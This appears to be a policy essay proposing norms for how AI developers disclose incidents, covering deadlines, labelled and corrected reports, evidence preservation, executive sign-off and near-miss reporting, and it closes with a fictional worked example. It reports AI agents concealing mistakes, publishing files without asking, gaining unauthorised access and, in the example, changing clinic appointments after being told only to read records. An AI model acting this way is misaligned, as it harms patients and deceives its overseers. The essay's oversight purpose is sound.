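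*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines that vary with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. This would spare developers from rushing to report trivial incidents, but on the first day they often don't know how severe an incident is, so an optimistic developer could give itself 15 days. It would be safer to base the deadline on the worst plausible outcome and extend it if the incident proves less severe.

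Early notices will contain mistakes, and some will turn out to be false alarms. To limit the damage from these errors, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes restricting initial reports to what the reporter can reasonably provide: the system involved, how people were using it, the main types of harm, their approximate extent and the suspected causes. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

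These labels would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI wrongly told Services Australia that it had found "no evidence" of access to credentials. If its investigators were still looking, "unknown" would have been more accurate and would have given the agency a reason to replace the credentials immediately.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A slower track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. That delay is reasonable for publication, but private notices in these cases should not come last, since the third parties may need to protect themselves. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but a norm of early private notice would require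 it to do so.

### Update at fixed times and correct earlier statements

Each notice should give the date of the next one. If a developer learns that an earlier statement was wrong, it should identify the statement and correct it at once.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that whoever files an incident report label it as initial, follow-up or final. The receiving body would number the first report so that later ones could cite it, and its system would record when each arrived. An official could then see what the developer had claimed and when. At Cruise, lawyers had to reconstruct much of this history from messages and interviews.

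OpenAI promised Australia "updates as further facts emerge", a weaker commitment than promising an update by a fixed date. If an agency hears nothing for two weeks, it can't tell whether the investigators have found nothing or have neglected to send an update.

Fixed dates for updates can't make a company honest. Cruise owed the federal road-safety agency an update on the tenth day, and used it to state that there were no updates. Deadlines also take up the time of engineers who might be fixing the problem. But an update with no news takes only a few minutes to write, and a false "no updates" gives the regulator a definite statement to penalise. The duty to correct also has to apply between the fixed dates, because a wrong statement about passwords can do harm within hours.

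Koopman concluded that Cruise's reluctance to admit what had happened caused "much worse organizational harm downstream". Cruise's leaders had left their first press statement unchanged, fearing that a correction would damage their credibility, and other companies may have the same fear.

### Reach a named person who can act

Developers should give notice of a serious failure to a named person with authority to act on it. They should keep trying until that person confirms that they have understood it.

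In testimony quoted by White, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had emailed a public inbox because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties". He accepted that it would have been better to go directly to government officials. Information Age also quotes him as saying that notices should reach "multiple members and aspects of government".

OpenAI's decision to report to a security address delayed the news, but it was understandable. Organisations publish these addresses to receive such reports, and technicians can close a security gap faster than a minister can. A developer that has to notify more than 100 organisations, as OpenAI did, may also not know who runs each of them.

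A developer can send the technical details to the security address, then telephone someone senior to say it has sent them. Governments could make this easier by naming one office that takes such calls and passes them on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, includes among its criteria an official channel for incident reports and formal arrangements for sharing them between institutions or notifying the public.

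Information about an incident can also fail to reach the people who need it inside a company. Cruise's crisis team had to work out for itself what the remote operators had already seen. Contractors who see something serious also need a named person to call.

### Tell those affected before the public

> Tell every affected person and organisation you can identify before you tell the public, or at the same time.

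OpenAI's promise to notify agencies "directly" implies, but does not state, that they will hear before the public does. The company notified the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and offered it a briefing, even though the institute's case fell below OpenAI's threshold for disclosure. But it did so only on 24 September, at about the time the Prime Minister made the Medicare breach public. The institute might reasonably have wanted to check its systems before journalists called.

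Disclosure becomes harder as an incident affects more organisations. One of them may leak the news, and waiting for the last to reply could leave everyone else uninformed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, describes how software companies have handled similar problems through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw, the companies that must repair it and sometimes a neutral coordinator agree on how and when to release the details. The paper also cites Vultron, a protocol that provides a formal model for cases with several vendors. A neutral coordinator could have helped after the tests by Irregular, when four competing developers each knew part of what had happened.

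The developer should set a publication date when it sends the first private notices. An affected organisation could ask for a short delay to repair its system or warn its customers, but should not be able to veto publication.

### Preserve the evidence and let outsiders examine it

AI developers should stop deleting any data that may relate to an incident as soon as they suspect one. They should also give an independent investigator access to the evidence.

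*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It recommends that a report identify the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, and the random seeds, which help investigators repeat a run. It also recommends that developers keep documents on training, evaluation and safeguards, and a log of the changes in each new version. In severe cases, investigators might need secure access to the system itself.

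To reconstruct what an agent did on the internet, a developer needs to keep the replies other computers sent the agent as well as its seeds and settings, because its actions also depended on those replies. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A developer that waits for such a demand may already have deleted some of the evidence.

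OpenAI holds that decisions about AI's progress must rest on evidence that people outside the leading developers can examine, as reported by Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Preparing for outside examination can also uncover incidents, as when Anthropic found its fourth while gathering transcripts for METR.

Cost and secrecy are serious obstacles. OpenAI's review of its old logs cost more than $500,000 a day. Logs can contain customers' private information, and access to an unreleased model could expose trade secrets or dangerous abilities. But keeping data is much cheaper than reading all of it, and an investigator can work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The investigator's independence is harder to ensure. Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm that investigated Cruise, so a regulator should at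 least approve the choice of investigator and receive the findings directly.

Outsiders who find a flaw also need protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. In aviation, by contrast, protected reports often come from the person who made the mistake. A safe harbour for researchers does not protect a developer from the consequences of its own incident, but it makes the developer less likely to be the only one who knows about it.

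### Make one executive answerable for completeness

Developers should name one executive to sign every report. Before signing, that person must ask the staff who handled the incident whether any material fact is missing.

The paralegal who drafted Cruise's first federal report said he had not known that the car had dragged a pedestrian. By the time Cruise released the review of the incident, it had created a chief safety officer role, but it did not say that the officer would certify reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on external reporting and on who is responsible for managing risk. The closest precedent for requiring a signature comes from the FDA. After a company submits a fraudulent application, the FDA requires the company's most senior responsible official to certify the new one.

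Lawyers are likely to resist signed admissions, which could help injured people sue, and an executive who might be personally liable could have every awkward sentence removed. The danger of prosecution may be smaller than executives fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main American law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, and argue that developers mostly bear no responsibility for what their agents did. But civil claims and state investigations remain possible, and other laws may apply. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said companies asking for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

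The fairest answer is to have the executive certify only that there was a reasonable search for missing facts, not that the report is free of error. An executive who signed without asking whether facts were missing would be penalised. Keeping the report itself out of evidence, as aviation does for some employees' reports, would remove more of the legal risk.

A single signatory could also suppress bad news. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI lets any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment for review, and employees who are overruled can take the case to senior leadership. That helps if a middle manager blocked the disclosure, but if senior leaders blocked it, the employee needs a route to the board or a regulator.

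### Say what you have withheld and why

> List each kind of fact you have left out, the reason, who has received it and when you expect to release it.

OpenAI reserves the right to delay details for security, legal or responsible-disclosure reasons. These reasons are legitimate, but "legal" could cover almost anything, and someone who sees only the finished report can't tell whether OpenAI used one of them. Anthropic did better in October by telling readers it was giving less detail than usual, though a list under this norm would also have mentioned the number of false visa applications.

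Security specialists may object that even a short list of what was withheld helps attackers. If a developer announces that it has withheld a flaw in a hospital's website, people will look for the flaw. The developer can avoid this by telling the public only that it has withheld technical details about an unnamed organisation, and giving the hospital the full list. Openness also has security benefits, and *FLARE-AI* cites studies in which disclosure by third parties improved security and greatly sped up the release of software patches. These studies cover ordinary software, however, and the paper warns that existing arrangements have little precedent for many problems specific to machine learning. A company can often patch a program within days, but changing how a model behaves may take longer and work less reliably.

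People also disagree about how much the public should be told. The Next Web notes that reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Confidentiality lets companies be franker and protects patients and customers. But it also prevents other developers from learning from the report and outsiders from noticing what is missing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that governments support independent incident databases, partly so that people can check companies' reports against them, which is possible only if some information is public.

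The best compromise is for the company to give the regulator a full report and publish a shorter one that opens with the same worst fact and lists what is missing. Officials can then compare the two to see whether the company used confidentiality to make the incident look smaller. The regulator should also publish what it did with the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes a criterion for this: whether official records since 2024 show that anyone received or handled specific AI incidents.

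### Report near misses

> Report any event that could have caused serious harm in slightly different circumstances, even if it caused none.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also checks whether reporting rules explicitly cover "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks". OpenAI's framework moves in this direction, since the company says it favours disclosure even when unsure how significant an incident is. It published six cases with the framework, including some in which models concealed mistakes or put files on the public internet without asking.

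The German wiki shows why such a rule is needed. OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding, not a security incident. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. The EU's Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a disused wiki full of posts fits neither category well.

Developers see odd behaviour constantly, and an official who receives 10,000 reports of it might miss the one that matters. Developers could also report many trivial cases to seem candid. For most near misses, a quarterly table with counts by type and a short description of the worst would be enough. Developers would need to use the same categories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident. *Open Problems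 in AI Incident Governance* recommends machine-readable reports so that researchers can add finer categories later. The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, but it relies on news coverage, so it can't count near misses that the press hasn't reported.

Each entry should give the date of the event and the date of its discovery. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in its six cases during the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, some 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the behaviour late. The gap between the dates would then be worth reporting, because it shows how long similar behaviour could continue unseen.

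### A worked example: three notices about one incident

Orrin Labs, a fictional developer, is testing an unreleased AI agent. At 9:00 a.m. on 1 March, an engineer discovers that the agent has been changing appointments in the booking system of Lakeside, a network of 14 clinics. Orrin stops the agent at 9:20. At 10:00 its chief safety officer, Dana Whitlock, phones Lakeside's chief operating officer rather than waiting until the 24-hour limit, because patients could miss treatment that same day.

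The written notice goes to Lakeside and the regulator the next morning:

> This is our initial report, as of 9:00 a.m. on 2 March. Our AI agent changed patients' appointments in Lakeside's booking system without permission, and some patients may miss treatment. Please compare every appointment changed since 26 February with a backup. We know the agent changed at least 41 appointments between 26 February and 1 March, and we estimate that it changed between 200 and 400 in total. We have stopped it and kept its logs. We don't know whether anyone has missed treatment, or whether the agent read medical records or took passwords, so please replace the booking system's passwords now. We are withholding from this email how the agent gained access. Lakeside's head of security has the details through a secure channel, and the regulator will receive them the same way by 4 March. We will send the next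 report at 9:00 a.m. on 4 March. Dana Whitlock approved this report and will answer calls at any hour.

Orrin does not yet know the cause, and Lakeside doesn't need to know it to restore the appointments. The request about passwords is there because the cause is unknown.

By the second notice, Lakeside has restored its schedule from a backup and telephoned the patients:

> This is our follow-up report of 4 March, 9:00 a.m. Nine patients missed appointments because of our agent's changes, and two of them received dialysis a day late. On 2 March we estimated that the agent had changed 200 to 400 appointments. The correct number is 463, because our first search left out two clinics. We know that the agent read the names and telephone numbers of those 463 patients, but no medical records. It also took one password, which Lakeside replaced on 2 March. A wrong network setting probably gave the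 agent access to the internet. We have paused 38 other tests that used the same setting, but we do not know whether they affected anyone else. We are withholding how the agent gained access from our public statement until Lakeside finishes its repair, which it expects to do by 12 March. We will report every Thursday and issue a final report on 31 March. Dana Whitlock approved this report.

The notice of 2 March was complete even though the first estimate was too low, because Orrin had labelled the figure as an estimate and corrected it at the next fixed date. Orrin and Lakeside made the incident public that afternoon, after Lakeside had reached the affected patients.

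> This is our final report, as of 9:00 a.m. on 31 March. Our agent changed 463 appointments at Lakeside. Nine patients missed treatment, and none of them needed hospital care as a result. We could have prevented this. On 14 January the same model changed records in a simulated booking system after we had told it only to read them. An employee reported this, and nobody followed it up. We found that report on 29 March. The network setting was wrong, as we suspected, and we have corrected it. One of the 38 paused tests had changed records at a second organisation. We told its managers on 9 March, and they have restored the records. An investigator approved by the regulator has our logs, the model version and its settings, and will report by 30 June. The public version of this report leaves out patients' details, the second organisation's name (at its request), and the technical details of how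 the agent gained access, which could help someone attack similar systems. We have made no corrections since 4 March. Dana Whitlock approved this report.

The table shows when each audience receives each fact.

| Fact | Lakeside | Regulator | Affected patients | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed appointments | By telephone within an hour | 24 hours | Before the public statement | 72 hours |
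| How many appointments it changed | 24 hours as an estimate, corrected at 72 hours | The same | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Individual patients' details | 24 hours | Only if it needs them | Their own only | Never |
| The stolen password | 24 hours as a possibility, confirmed at 72 hours | The same | 72 hours | 72 hours, after Lakeside has replaced it |
| How the agent gained access | 24 hours, by secure channel | 72 hours, by secure channel | No | A general description at 30 days |
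| The wrong network setting | 72 hours as a suspicion | The same | 30 days | 30 days, once confirmed |
| The warning in January | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Logs, model version and settings | Entries about its own system, on request | All, on request | No | Model version at 30 days |

People could reasonably dispute some of these entries. Other developers might be using the same network setting, and they would not hear about it for a month under the public timetable. The regulator could warn them privately on 4 March without Orrin having to publish a cause that might turn out to be wrong.

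The January warning would be the most tempting fact to leave out. It shows that Orrin could have prevented the incident, so the nine patients could use it in a lawsuit, and nobody at Lakeside could have known about it without being told. If Orrin had left it out, the final report would have looked just as complete, and only the employee or an investigator with access to Orrin's records could have shown that something was missing. Even with the warning included, a regulator may ask why Orrin took four weeks to find a report by its own employee.
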